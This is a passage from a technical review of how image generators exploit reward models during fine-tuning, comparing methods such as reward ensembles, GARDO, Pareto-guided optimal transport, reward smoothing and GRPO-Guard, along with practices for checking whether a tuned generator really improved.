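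No rule for combining rewards helps when none of them penalizes the flaw. For the handbag and toaster prompt described earlier, HPSv2, Grounding DINO and ORM gave the clean picture 0.23, 0.90 and 0.60, and the flawed one 0.29, 0.90 and 1.00. The mean, median and minimum are all higher for the flawed picture.

### Fréchet distances from several extractors

The clearest evidence for ensembles comes from FD-loss, which uses gradient descent rather than reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues add up the Fréchet distances from several extractors, dividing each by its current value as they did with Inception alone:

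loss = sum over extractors of FDᵢ / (current value of FDᵢ + 0.01)

The gradient of each term is nearly the gradient of log FDᵢ, so this is almost the same as minimizing the product of the distances. No extractor dominates merely because its distances are large. But one distance can double without changing the product if another halves.

The table shows pMF-B after 50 epochs of tuning on different combinations. FDr3, calculated here from the separate ratios, is a held-out measure for all these runs. Lower is better in every column.

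| Extractors used for tuning | FID | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | FDr3 (held-out) | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.31 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 11.79 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 9.95 | 10.81 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.93 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2 and Inception | 0.89 | 8.66 | 6.83 | 13.75 | 6.56 | 5.95 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 5.10 | 4.20 |

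Adding SigLIP2 and MAE to Inception lowered FDr6 from 10.81 to 4.20, while FID rose only from 0.81 to 0.94. Some of the drop in FDr6 is automatic because it includes both added models. The held-out measures are better evidence, and they also improved, with the CLIP ratio falling from 21.07 to 9.81 and FDr3 falling by about half.

A larger ensemble isn't always better. Adding Inception to SigLIP2 improved FID but worsened the CLIP ratio from 10.84 to 13.75. It also lowered SigLIP2's inflated Inception Score from 399 to 308, closer to the 232 of real photographs. The ensemble beat SigLIP2 alone on the held-out average only after MAE was added. Inception learned from category labels, SigLIP2 from captions and MAE from hidden patches, which probably makes their errors less alike.

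The benefit was greater for JiT-B. Tuning it with all three extractors instead of Inception alone lowered its FDr6 from 22.48 to 5.53 but raised its FID from 0.76 to 1.00.

### A reward for artifacts

For text-to-image generators, Hong and colleagues first combined two per-image rewards, HPSv2 and Grounding DINO. On the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, each reward alone made the pictures less realistic than the base model's, but the combination made them slightly more realistic. However, the colours were still over-saturated. Objects were also still distorted, because neither reward reliably penalizes distortions.

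Hong and colleagues therefore built a reward for this gap. *ArtifactReward* uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, to judge whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the model's probability of answering "no", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "no" has a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the reward is 0.75.

They didn't change the vision-language model's weights. They only improved the question, using about 200 labelled pictures and the following loop:

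1. Ask the current question about the labelled pictures and collect the wrong answers.
2. Have a language model analyse the errors and rewrite the question.
3. Keep the versions that give the correct labels the highest probability, and repeat.

The first version asked whether the image had unrealistic-looking artifacts. The final version lists irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles.

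ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 test pairs, compared with 133 for ImageReward, the best of the eight existing reward models tested. If the test pairs overlap with the pictures used to improve the question, the 161 figure overstates ArtifactReward's accuracy on new pictures.

The table shows Hong and colleagues' results from adding ArtifactReward to three rewards for the larger Janus-Pro. T2I-R1 is an existing ensemble of four rewards: HPSv2, Grounding DINO, ORM and a model that answers questions about the picture. The scores are again GPT-4o's on WISE, and higher is better.

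| Reward | Realism, without ArtifactReward | Realism, with it | Aesthetics, without ArtifactReward | Aesthetics, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.475 | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.582 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.570 | 0.647 | 0.676 | 0.588 |
| T2I-R1 (four rewards) | 0.593 | 0.645 | 0.673 | 0.600 |

With HPSv2 alone, realism fell below the base model's 0.547. Adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.661, higher than the four-member ensemble reached by adding three rewards that do not measure realism. Aesthetic scores fell, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour, but they stayed above the base model's 0.553.

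Both ArtifactReward and the judge are vision-language models, so they may miss the same faults. ArtifactReward also stays fixed during tuning, so in a longer run the generator could learn to produce distortions that ArtifactReward doesn't detect.

The weight of the new term matters as well. ArtifactReward gave the clean handbag picture 0.79 and the flawed one 0.44. In a plain sum with HPSv2, the clean picture now scores higher, 1.02 to 0.73. But if the sum also includes Grounding DINO and ORM, the flawed one still scores higher, 2.63 to 2.52, because ORM's error is larger than ArtifactReward's correction.

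### Rewards that conflict

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, show how badly a weighted sum can balance rewards. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with four rewards: CLIP, HPS and two newer preference models, ICT and HP. They sent the rewards' gradients back into the generator instead of using reinforcement learning. ICT and HP predicted human choices correctly in about 88% of cases, HPS in 73% and CLIP in 60%.

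With equal weights, the tuned model's pictures beat the untuned model's 83% of the time on HPS, but only 47% to 52% of the time on the other three rewards. Reducing HPS to a tenth of the total weight only lowered its win rate to 80%. HPS was evidently the easiest of the four rewards to raise, and the weights don't account for that difference.

The rewards can also conflict. When Ba and colleagues tuned on CLIP alone for 400 steps, the CLIP score rose by 7.3%, while HP fell by 4.4% and HPS by 2.8%.

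Their alternative compares pictures on each reward separately instead of reducing the rewards to a single number. One picture *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of pictures that no other picture dominates. In the earlier example, neither A nor B dominates the other, so both are on the frontier. A third picture scoring 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 is off the frontier because both A and B dominate it.

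Before tuning, Ba and colleagues generate 50 pictures for each prompt and find that prompt's frontier. During tuning, they move the scores of dominated pictures toward the frontier. They choose a target for each picture using optimal transport, which matches pictures to targets so that the total squared distance between their score vectors is as small as possible. The matching has to cover the whole frontier, so the pictures don't all move toward the same compromise.

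Ba and colleagues argue that ordinary methods cause reward hacking because their loss, C minus the weighted rewards, uses the same upper limit C for every prompt. But C is a constant and doesn't affect the gradient, so a wrong value can't do any harm by itself. A frontier more likely helps because it gives each prompt a target that real samples have already reached, whereas a weighted sum keeps rewarding higher scores after no genuine improvement is possible for that prompt.

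GPT-4o also checks the pictures periodically for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the method drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. In a test on 200 samples, GPT-4o agreed with human experts 90.5% of the time. After the method removes the weaker rewards, it continues training on ICT and HP, and moves each new picture toward others that dominate it for the same prompt.

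The tuned model beat the untuned one on both ICT and HP for 48% of prompts, compared with 36% for the best alternative. It won on all four rewards for only 17%. If the rewards were independent, one of two equally good models would beat the other on both ICT and HP about 25% of the time and on all four rewards about 6% of the time. The 17% is therefore a real improvement, but most pictures still lost on at least one reward. The tuned model's win rate was lowest on CLIP, at 44%.

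PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, which were not used as training rewards, all rose slightly. Human annotators preferred the resulting pictures to the untuned model's in 76% of comparisons and to those from a weighted sum of rewards in 80%, but to those from a generator tuned on HP alone in only 61%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using a more accurate reward model, and less from how several are combined.

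### Measuring a reward model's confidence

A second reward can also show when the first is unreliable, without being added to the training reward. An earlier method, confidence-aware reward optimization (Kim et al., 2024), checks reliability with just one reward model. It scores the same picture against its own prompt, such as "a red cube on a blue ball", and against contrasting prompts, such as "a blue cube on a red ball". If the score is nearly as high with the wrong prompt, it is weak evidence that the picture matches the right one.

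The method turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Suppose it first divides every score by 0.1, which sharpens the differences. A picture that scores 0.80 with its own prompt and 0.30 with the contrasting prompt then gets a reward of 0.99. If it scores 0.79 with the contrasting prompt, the reward is only 0.52.

Any bonus that is equal for all prompts cancels out, so a reward model's general preference for vivid colours would have little effect. But the penalty for a general fault cancels out too. A picture of a badly distorted red cube on a blue ball still fits its own prompt much better than the other prompt, so it keeps a high reward.

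### GARDO

GARDO (gated and adaptive regularization with diversity-aware optimization), introduced by He and colleagues in December 2025, applies the KL penalty only where the proxy reward looks unreliable. An ordinary KL penalty slows learning because it also restrains images whose high scores are warranted.

To find those pictures, GARDO compares a picture's win rates w in the batch under different reward models. The uncertainty of picture x is

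U(x) = w(proxy reward) − average of w(auxiliary rewards)

The two auxiliary rewards are ImageReward and the LAION aesthetics predictor. Suppose a picture beats 90% of the batch on text accuracy, the proxy, but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty is the proxy win rate minus the average of the other two, or 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. A picture with win rates of 90%, 80% and 90% has an uncertainty of 0.05. Win rates put all the rewards on the same scale, and the subtraction flags only pictures that the proxy ranks higher than the auxiliary rewards do. If the proxy ranks a picture lower, the uncertainty is negative, which is harmless because the generator gains nothing from a low proxy rank.

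GARDO doesn't add the auxiliary rewards to the reward being optimized. A picture flagged as uncertain keeps its full advantage, but the KL penalty now discourages the model from changing in response to it. At first, GARDO penalizes the most uncertain 10% of pictures, or two to three in a group of 24. That share grows by a tenth if average uncertainty rises above its highest value in the last 20 rounds, and shrinks by a tenth if average uncertainty drops below its lowest.

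GARDO also updates the reference model during training, because the penalty against a fixed reference grows as the generator improves and can block further progress. It replaces the reference with a copy of the current generator whenever the KL divergence exceeds 0.0001, and otherwise after at most 100 updates. The penalty therefore limits how fast the generator drifts, but not how far. The mathematical bound by Laidlaw and colleagues from the first section depends on staying close to the base model, so it no longer offers much protection after many replacements.

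The last component rewards variety. GARDO represents each picture as a vector of DINOv3 features and measures its distance d to the most similar picture in the group. It then multiplies positive advantages by d and leaves negative ones unchanged, so a poor picture gains nothing from being unusual. An advantage of 1.34 becomes 0.40 if d is 0.3 and 0.07 if d is 0.05. He and colleagues describe this step as amplifying the advantages of varied pictures. But distances between pictures for the same prompt are usually well below 1, so the published formula shrinks all positive advantages, especially those of near-duplicates.

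### GARDO's results

He and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on text accuracy for 600 updates and on the GenEval object tests for 2,000. They list the aesthetic score and ImageReward among their unseen measures, but the table omits both because GARDO uses them to decide which pictures to penalize. Variety is the average distance between DINOv3 features, and GARDO rewards this distance directly. Higher is better in every column.

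| Task and method | Task accuracy | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 27.9 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Text, penalty on all pictures | 0.86 | 22.45 | 28.6 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text, GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
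| GenEval, penalty on all pictures | 0.81 | 22.50 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

On text, GARDO learned almost as fast as training without a penalty and kept all three unseen scores at or slightly above the base model's. On GenEval it prevented most of the damage, but HPSv3 and PickScore still ended below the base model's.

The ordinary penalty preserved HPSv3 and PickScore scores better on both tasks, but the generator learned more slowly. With enough training, a generator tuned with this penalty may reach the same accuracy with little loss of quality, as one did on GenEval in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Compared with a well-tuned penalty, GARDO therefore probably improves training speed more than final image quality.

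Some of that speed may come from a weaker average penalty. GARDO's penalty has a weight of 0.04 but initially applies to only a tenth of the pictures, so it averages 0.004 per picture. The ordinary penalty in the table has a weight of 0.01 and applies to all of them. A run that penalized a random tenth would show how much the choice of pictures matters, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

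Without the diversity step, GARDO's HPSv3 score was 9.22 on text and 8.61 on GenEval, so the selective penalty and the resets account for most of the recovery. The diversity step added the rest and raised variety on GenEval from 19.98 to 24.95. When GARDO was used with DiffusionNFT, a different reinforcement learning method, HPSv3 rose to 12.17, but variety still fell to 14.57, a third below the base model's.

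GARDO also helped the generator learn skills that the base model lacked. After training on prompts with one to nine objects, it drew exactly ten objects 38% of the time, compared with 28% for a generator trained without a penalty and 1% for the base model.

Longer training showed a drawback of moving the reference model. Between 600 and 1,400 updates on text, accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and PickScore fell from 22.41 to 22.31, leaving both below the base model's scores. These changes are small, but they would be expected if the generator keeps drifting.

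He and colleagues also compared GARDO with an ordinary weighted sum, which gave text accuracy a weight of 0.8 and each auxiliary reward a weight of 0.1, without a KL penalty. Training on the sum improved text accuracy much more slowly than GARDO did. The comparison covers only text accuracy, so it doesn't show which approach better preserves general image quality.

Unlike an ordinary penalty, GARDO doesn't penalize a flawed picture at all if the auxiliary rewards also rank it highly, because the picture's uncertainty is then low. This could easily happen with distorted objects, since both auxiliary rewards ranked the distorted picture higher in many of Hong and colleagues' test pairs.

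### Smoothing the reward

In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim make a single reward model more reliable without adding other models. They compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny change to a picture completely changes a classifier's answer. If a small, meaningless change can raise a picture's score a lot, the high score probably reflects a quirk of the reward model. Their method, RSA-FT, therefore replaces a picture's score with the lowest score among all pictures within a small distance ρ of it. This applies the minimum rule to slightly altered copies of one picture instead of to several reward models.

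Checking every nearby picture is impossible, so RSA-FT takes one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. For small steps, the result is approximately

smoothed reward = reward − ρ × (steepness of the reward at that picture)

Suppose one picture scores 0.90 where the steepness is 30, and another scores 0.80 where it is 5. With ρ = 0.01, the smoothed rewards are 0.60 and 0.75, so the second picture ranks higher. RSA-FT also changes the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, and computes the update at those changed weights. Like the work of Ba and colleagues, it passes the reward's gradient into the generator and is not reinforcement learning in the sense that GRPO is.

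When Kim and Sim tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, steepness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. This is weak evidence that steepness causes the damage, because any two quantities that change steadily during a training run will correlate.

The tuning results are more persuasive. Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to four existing methods for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and HPSv2.1, PickScore and ImageReward rose each time. The largest gain on the DrawBench prompts was for AlignProp, where HPSv2.1 rose from 25.1 to 29.6, PickScore from 20.98 to 21.51 and ImageReward from −0.03 to 0.27. The optimized score itself improved, so smoothing didn't simply hold the generator back. But PickScore and ImageReward can rise with HPSv2 even when pictures become over-saturated, as Wang and colleagues found.

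Smoothing should work best against exploits that depend on fine patterns, such as faint noise. It can't correct a broad bias. If a reward model's score rises gradually as colours become more vivid, for example, smoothing leaves that bias nearly unchanged.

### Repairing the update

*GRPO-Guard* leaves the reward unchanged and corrects a fault in GRPO's clipping. Clipping should stop an update from making a high-scoring picture much more probable once the probability ratio ρ rises above 1 + ε. But in flow models the calculated ratios are biased, and the upper limit has no effect. The ratios recorded in Flow-GRPO never exceeded 1 + ε at any denoising step, and clipping at the lower limit occurred only at the final step.

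A small bias is enough to let steps escape clipping because ε is only 0.0001. If the bias lowers every ratio by 0.0003, a step with a true ratio of 1.0003 appears to have a ratio of 1 and isn't clipped. Clipping therefore doesn't limit updates that favour a picture with an undeserved high score. GRPO-Guard corrects the ratios so that clipping affects about equal shares of steps at the upper and lower limits throughout denoising.

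Human evaluators compared 100 pairs of images for each of the GenEval and text tasks, and clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's image quality to that of the uncorrected methods. On the text task with a KL penalty, GRPO-Guard also learned faster than Flow-GRPO and scored higher on general quality. But on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GRPO-Guard used a learning rate of 0.0001, a third of the uncorrected method's, and smaller updates alone would reduce the damage.

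Clipping, when it works, limits the size of each update but not its direction. If the reward is consistently higher for blurred backgrounds, a generator trained with GRPO-Guard can still learn to produce them over many small updates. A developer can combine GRPO-Guard with an ensemble or with GARDO's selective penalty, since each addresses a different part of the problem.

### Shared errors, weights and cost

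The main limit of every ensemble is how similar its members' errors are. If each of M members has an error with variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation c, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (c + (1 − c)/M)

Averaging three reward models reduces the error variance by two thirds if their errors are independent, but by only 13% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would reduce it by just 20%. PickScore and HPSv2 probably share many errors because both are based on CLIP and trained on similar data. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking in language models but don't eliminate it.

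The FD-loss results show that extractors with different training help more, but Yang and colleagues believe that generated pictures still contain imperfections that none of their six extractors detects.

Choosing which rewards to combine and how to weight them is another tuning problem. Dividing each Fréchet distance by its current value removes differences in scale, but using three extractors trained on captions and one trained on patches would still give captions three times the influence. Adding a reward can also make optimization harder. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, adding a frozen, whitened copy of Inception worsened every measure. Developers who try many weights and keep the version with the best held-out score are in effect optimizing that score too.

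The amount of extra computation varies widely. GARDO's two auxiliary models are small, and He and colleagues call the computation they add negligible. Ba and colleagues spent two hours computing the frontiers, about 12% of the training time, after which each step took only 3% longer. ArtifactReward has to run a 7-billion-parameter model on every picture, and that model is as large as the bigger of the two generators it helped to tune.

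Each score added to the reward also leaves one fewer for checking the results. Tuning on three extractors instead of one left Yang and colleagues with three held-out extractors instead of five. A developer who tunes a text-to-image generator on HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward can no longer treat a rise in any of them as independent evidence that the pictures improved.

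## Checking whether the tuned generator really improved

The proxy reward nearly always improves during tuning, so that alone is weak evidence that the pictures got better. Developers need other checks, the first of which must start before tuning.

### Reserve some measures before tuning

A measure is independent evidence of improvement only if it played no part in producing the result. Most developers know to leave some measures out of the reward. But they also save many checkpoints (copies of the generator's weights at different points in tuning), and if they keep the one that scores best on a measure, that measure is no longer independent evidence.

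Choosing the checkpoint with the best score overstates its quality, partly because of chance. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and random variation in FID has a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of ten normally distributed values is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen checkpoint appears about 0.08 better than it is. With fifty checkpoints, the overstatement is about 0.11. Selection also favours checkpoints whose scores are too high because of errors in the measure. If PickScore is slightly too high for images with saturated colours, the checkpoint with the highest PickScore will tend to produce saturated colours, even if PickScore was never in the reward.

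A developer therefore needs *monitoring measures* for choosing a checkpoint and separate *final measures* that stay unused until the checkpoint is chosen. The developer also needs to divide the real pictures in a similar way. In the ImageNet experiments with Flow-Map GRPO, Li and colleagues took 100 photographs from each of 100 categories and used 50 per category for the reward, 30 for validation and 20 for the final test. They trained every variant for 400 epochs and evaluated the last checkpoint, so they did not have to choose one.

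The reward and the final measures (FID, precision and recall) all compared generated and real pictures using Inception features. Testing against separate photographs shows that the generator did more than fit the 50 reference pictures in each category, but not whether it exploited weaknesses in Inception. Checking that would require a different feature extractor.

The measures reserved for checking should also differ from one another. Li and colleagues tuned a text-to-image version of MeanFlow, a few-step generator, on the GenEval object tests, then scored it on the DrawBench prompts. Higher is better for every measure.

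| Measure | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval accuracy (proxy) | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| PickScore | 21.63 | 21.82 |
| ImageReward | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| UnifiedReward | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.54 | 5.39 |
| DeQA (technical image quality) | 4.17 | 3.21 |

A developer who had held out only PickScore, ImageReward and UnifiedReward for evaluation would have judged this run a success and missed a 23% fall in DeQA. DeQA rose slightly for a second generator that Li and colleagues tuned on GenEval, so the damage is hard to predict from the reward alone.

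A measure also becomes less independent when researchers use it to choose a method's settings. Gao and colleagues kept the three extractors in FDr3 out of AdvFD's training objective, but they report FDr3 for each variant they tried, and those values may have guided their choice. Still, picking the best of a few variants is unlikely to explain improvements of 29% to 41% on the JiT models.

### Stop where the curves part

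During tuning, the developer plots the proxy and the monitoring measures at every checkpoint, starting with the base model. Each checkpoint needs to generate the same number of images, with the sampler, step count and guidance that users will get. Otherwise a change in sampling can look like an effect of tuning.

Tuning can continue while all the curves improve. If the monitoring measures level off while the proxy keeps improving, further updates bring no visible benefit. If they get worse, the developer should return to the last checkpoint before the decline. In Gao and colleagues' JiT-B run, which used gradient descent on FID, a developer monitoring CLIP would have chosen the checkpoint at 50,000 steps over the one at 75,000.

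One bad point may be noise. A turn is more convincing if it lasts for several checkpoints or exceeds the variation between repeated runs.

The curves can all keep improving even when much of the proxy's gain is specific to the proxy. When Yang and colleagues tuned pMF-B on Inception by gradient descent, scores from all five held-out extractors improved, but by much less than FID. So the developer should compare the sizes of the gains as well as their directions. Faults that none of the plotted measures detect will not appear in the curves.

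### Measure variety separately

*Precision* and *recall* measure the quality of single pictures and the variety of the set separately. In the usual versions, which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues introduced in 2019, the evaluator first turns every picture into a feature vector. The evaluator then draws a sphere around each real picture that just reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour, often with k = 3. Precision is the share of generated pictures that lie inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of real pictures that lie inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated pictures.

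A collapsed set of generated pictures shows the difference between precision and recall. With one feature and k = 1, suppose four real pictures have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the sphere around each has a radius of 1. Four nearly identical generated pictures have the values 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. All four fall inside a real picture's sphere, so precision is 100%. The spheres around the generated pictures have a radius of 0.01 and contain just the real picture at 1, so recall is 25%.

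Recall can be misleading when the generator makes an outlier. If a fifth generated picture has the value 10, its nearest generated neighbour is 8.97 away, so its sphere is large enough to contain the real pictures at 2 and 3. Recall rises to 75%, although the new picture doesn't resemble any real one. Precision falls to 80%, which is one reason to read the two together. Coverage, the share of real pictures with a generated picture inside their own spheres, avoids this problem because a generated outlier can't enlarge the spheres around real pictures.

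Measuring only precision would have missed a failure in the Flow-Map GRPO experiments. When Li and colleagues replaced their noise schedule with constant noise, precision rose from the base model's 0.591 to 0.609, but recall fell from 0.340 to 0.214. With the intended schedule, precision rose to 0.774 and recall to 0.421.

Higher precision is not always better. In Yang and colleagues' tests, real validation photographs had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66, while the nine untuned generators had higher precision (0.78 to 0.81) but lower recall (0.50 to 0.63). The generators' pictures stayed closer to common kinds of photograph than real photographs do, so the values for real photographs are a better target than the highest possible precision.

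Both measures pool pictures from all prompts, so they can miss repetition among pictures made from the same prompt. To detect it, the developer generates several pictures for each prompt and averages the distances between the feature vectors of every pair. The cosine distance, which He and colleagues use, is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it equals 0 when they point the same way. The next table compares three invented sets of four pictures, each of which has six pairs.

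| Set | Distances between the six pairs | Average distance | Average distance to the most similar picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different pictures | 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Four near-copies of one picture | 0.02 for every pair | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Two near-copies each of two pictures | 0.02, 0.02, 0.32, 0.32, 0.32, 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The average distance identifies the fully collapsed set but is the same for the first and third sets, which can be told apart by each picture's distance to the one most similar to it. In the first set, the pairs at 0.18 and 0.20 have no picture in common, so two pictures have a nearest distance of 0.18 and two have 0.20. Neither distance measures quality, and random distortions can raise both, so an increase counts as an improvement only if the pictures still look right.

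### Look for copied training pictures

Copies of training photographs can score well on every measure discussed so far, because they look realistic and, if there are enough different ones, varied. *M3-Score*, which concerns generated medical images, therefore treats memorization separately from fidelity and coverage.

To check for copying, the developer searches the training set for the picture nearest to each generated one. A small pixel distance does not prove copying, because two photographs of a plain blue sky are also close. To correct for this, Stein and colleagues divided the distance by the typical distance between the training photograph and its neighbours. If a generated picture is 4 units from a training photograph whose neighbours are typically 20 away, the ratio is 4/20, or 0.2, and the picture may be a copy. If the neighbours are typically 5 away, the ratio is 0.8, and the match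 is unremarkable.

The search for copied training images also has to be run on the base model, to show whether tuning increased copying, and on real photographs from outside the training set, to show how often unrelated pictures fall below the threshold. Someone then has to look at the flagged pairs.

Detecting rare copies requires a large sample. If one generated picture in 10,000 is a copy, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. A sample of 50,000 contains five on average and has less than a 1% chance of containing none.

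Pixel distances also miss copies that the generator has cropped, mirrored or recoloured. Repeating the search with DINOv2 features can find some of these, but it also flags new pictures of the same subject, so the visual check becomes more important.

Tuning on FID does little to encourage copying, but an adversarial reward model is trained repeatedly on the same reference pictures. If the set is small, the model may memorize it and give high scores to copies. Adv-GRPO worked with as few as 200 reference pictures, so checking for copies is especially important with a set that small.

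### Run a blind comparison

The last step is to ask people which generator's pictures they prefer without revealing which is which. Yang and colleagues' study is a useful example to follow. Voters saw two grids of nine pictures from the same ImageNet category and either chose the one with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. The researchers did not select the pictures for quality, and they hid the generators' names and randomized which grid appeared on the left. When they compared a tuned generator with its base model, both started from the same noise.

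Seventeen participants cast 2,929 valid votes. Yang and colleagues counted each tie as half a win for each side, so a generator with 50% wins, 20% ties and 30% losses would score 60%. Voters preferred the tuned generator to its base model in all three families (pMF, iMF and JiT). The researchers also compared three generators with real validation photographs. The tuned pMF-H did best of the three, but voters still preferred the photographs.

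Voters preferred the photographs to the tuned pMF-H's images, but FID favors the generator, which scores 0.77 against 1.68 for the photographs (lower is better). FDr6, where lower is also better, matches the voters' preference, with 1.89 for the generator and 1 for the photographs. Precision and recall are almost no help here, because the generator's values, 0.77 and 0.68, are close to those of the photographs.

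Every tuned generator in the study had been trained by gradient descent on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together, so no one voted on the version tuned on Inception alone. In their appendix, Yang and colleagues give only their own impression, that the Inception-only pMF-B looks better than its base model but not necessarily better than some other generators with an FID between 1.0 and 1.5.

If the votes were spread evenly over the six comparisons, each received about 490. The margin of error would then be about 4.4 percentage points, assuming independent votes. But each participant cast about 170 votes on average, so individual tastes could affect the results more than this margin reflects.

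Detecting a small preference takes many votes. A developer needs about 200 independent votes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60%, and nearly 800 for a preference of 55%.

Human comparisons can catch faults that every automatic measure misses, and they can overturn a good score, as they did for the retrained-PickScore version of Adv-GRPO. But voters can miss rare faults, since a defect in one picture out of 100 appears in only about 9% of nine-picture grids. Voters also can't recognize copied training pictures. Variety and the match to a prompt need separate questions, because a question about fidelity gives little information about either.

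### CMMD and the Monge Inception Distance

Better automatic measures would make the earlier steps more reliable. Jayasumana and colleagues proposed *CMMD* in 2024 as a replacement for FID. It uses CLIP features and the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance based on average similarities that Flow-Map GRPO also used as a reward. For feature vectors x and y, CMMD measures similarity with a Gaussian kernel:

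k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2s²))

The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the constant s.

With this kernel, the comparison covers more than means and covariances. With s = 1, the two-picture generator described earlier has a squared discrepancy of about 0.04 from the standard normal distribution, so it no longer gets a perfect score. According to *M3-Score*, CMMD has no sample-size bias, needs fewer pictures than FID, and behaved consistently in tests where FID contradicted human ratings.

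CMMD compares images using CLIP features. This makes it a good final measure for a generator tuned on Inception features, but a poor one after tuning on PickScore or HPSv2, which are both versions of CLIP. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), a paper on faster sampling, reports CMMD beside FID and overstates its case by claiming that CMMD avoids FID's drawbacks, since CLIP has weaknesses too.

The *Monge Inception Distance* mainly addresses the number of pictures. Berthet, Wu and colleagues, in *MIND* (2026), base it on the sliced Wasserstein distance. In general, this distance works as follows:

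1. Project the real and generated feature vectors onto a random direction, which turns each vector into one number.
2. Sort both sets of numbers and pair the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on.
3. Average the gaps between the pairs, usually after squaring them, and repeat for many directions.

Sorting compares the whole distribution along each direction. The two-picture generator has an average squared gap of about 0.40 from the standard normal distribution, instead of 0. Berthet and colleagues found that the new distance with 5,000 pictures correlates strongly with FID at 50,000, so it is convenient for plotting many checkpoints. But because it matches FID closely, it also repeats some of FID's wrong rankings. The distance uses Inception features by default, so after tuning on FID the developer should calculate it with another extractor, which the method allows.

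No published tuning run appears to have targeted CMMD or the Monge Inception Distance, but Yang and colleagues list earlier generators trained on the maximum mean discrepancy and on sliced Wasserstein distances, so optimizing such measures is feasible. The reinforcement learning reward in Flow-Map GRPO is closer to CMMD, but it uses Inception features and a cubic kernel, (xᵀy/2048 + 1)³. With one feature, this kind of kernel compares only the averages of the values, their squares and their cubes. These are the same for the two-picture generator and the standard normal distribution, so the generator would again get a perfect score. Li and colleagues' results therefore don't show how well CMMD would resist hacking. CMMD's feature extractor, CLIP, is fixed, so a generator could probably learn to exploit it as others have exploited Inception.

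### Choosing among three checkpoints

Suppose a developer tunes an ImageNet generator by reinforcement learning with an FID-based reward and saves three checkpoints. The developer uses DINOv2 features for monitoring and reserves CLIP features and human votes for the end. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Measure | Base model | 300 updates | 600 updates | 900 updates | Real photographs |
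|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID (proxy, lower is better) | 4.60 | 4.10 | 3.75 | 3.42 | 1.68 |
| DINOv2 ratio (lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 1.0 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Average distance within a category | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Suspected copies in 50,000 pictures | 6 | 7 | 8 | 31 | 5 |

A developer who looked only at FID would keep the checkpoint at 900 updates, even though the last 300 updates lowered FID by 9% without improving the DINOv2 ratio. Recall and the distance between images in the same category both fell below the base model's values, so the generator lost variety. FID can miss a loss of variety within categories. The number of suspected copies also rose from 8 to 31, far more than chance would explain.

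The checkpoint at 600 updates is better than the one at 300 on both FID and DINOv2. Their small differences in variety and copying could easily be noise, so the developer chooses the checkpoint at 600 and only then calculates the final measures. Its CLIP ratio is 16.9, compared with 17.8 for the base model. In 800 blind votes, it scores 57% against the base model, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and 28% against real photographs.

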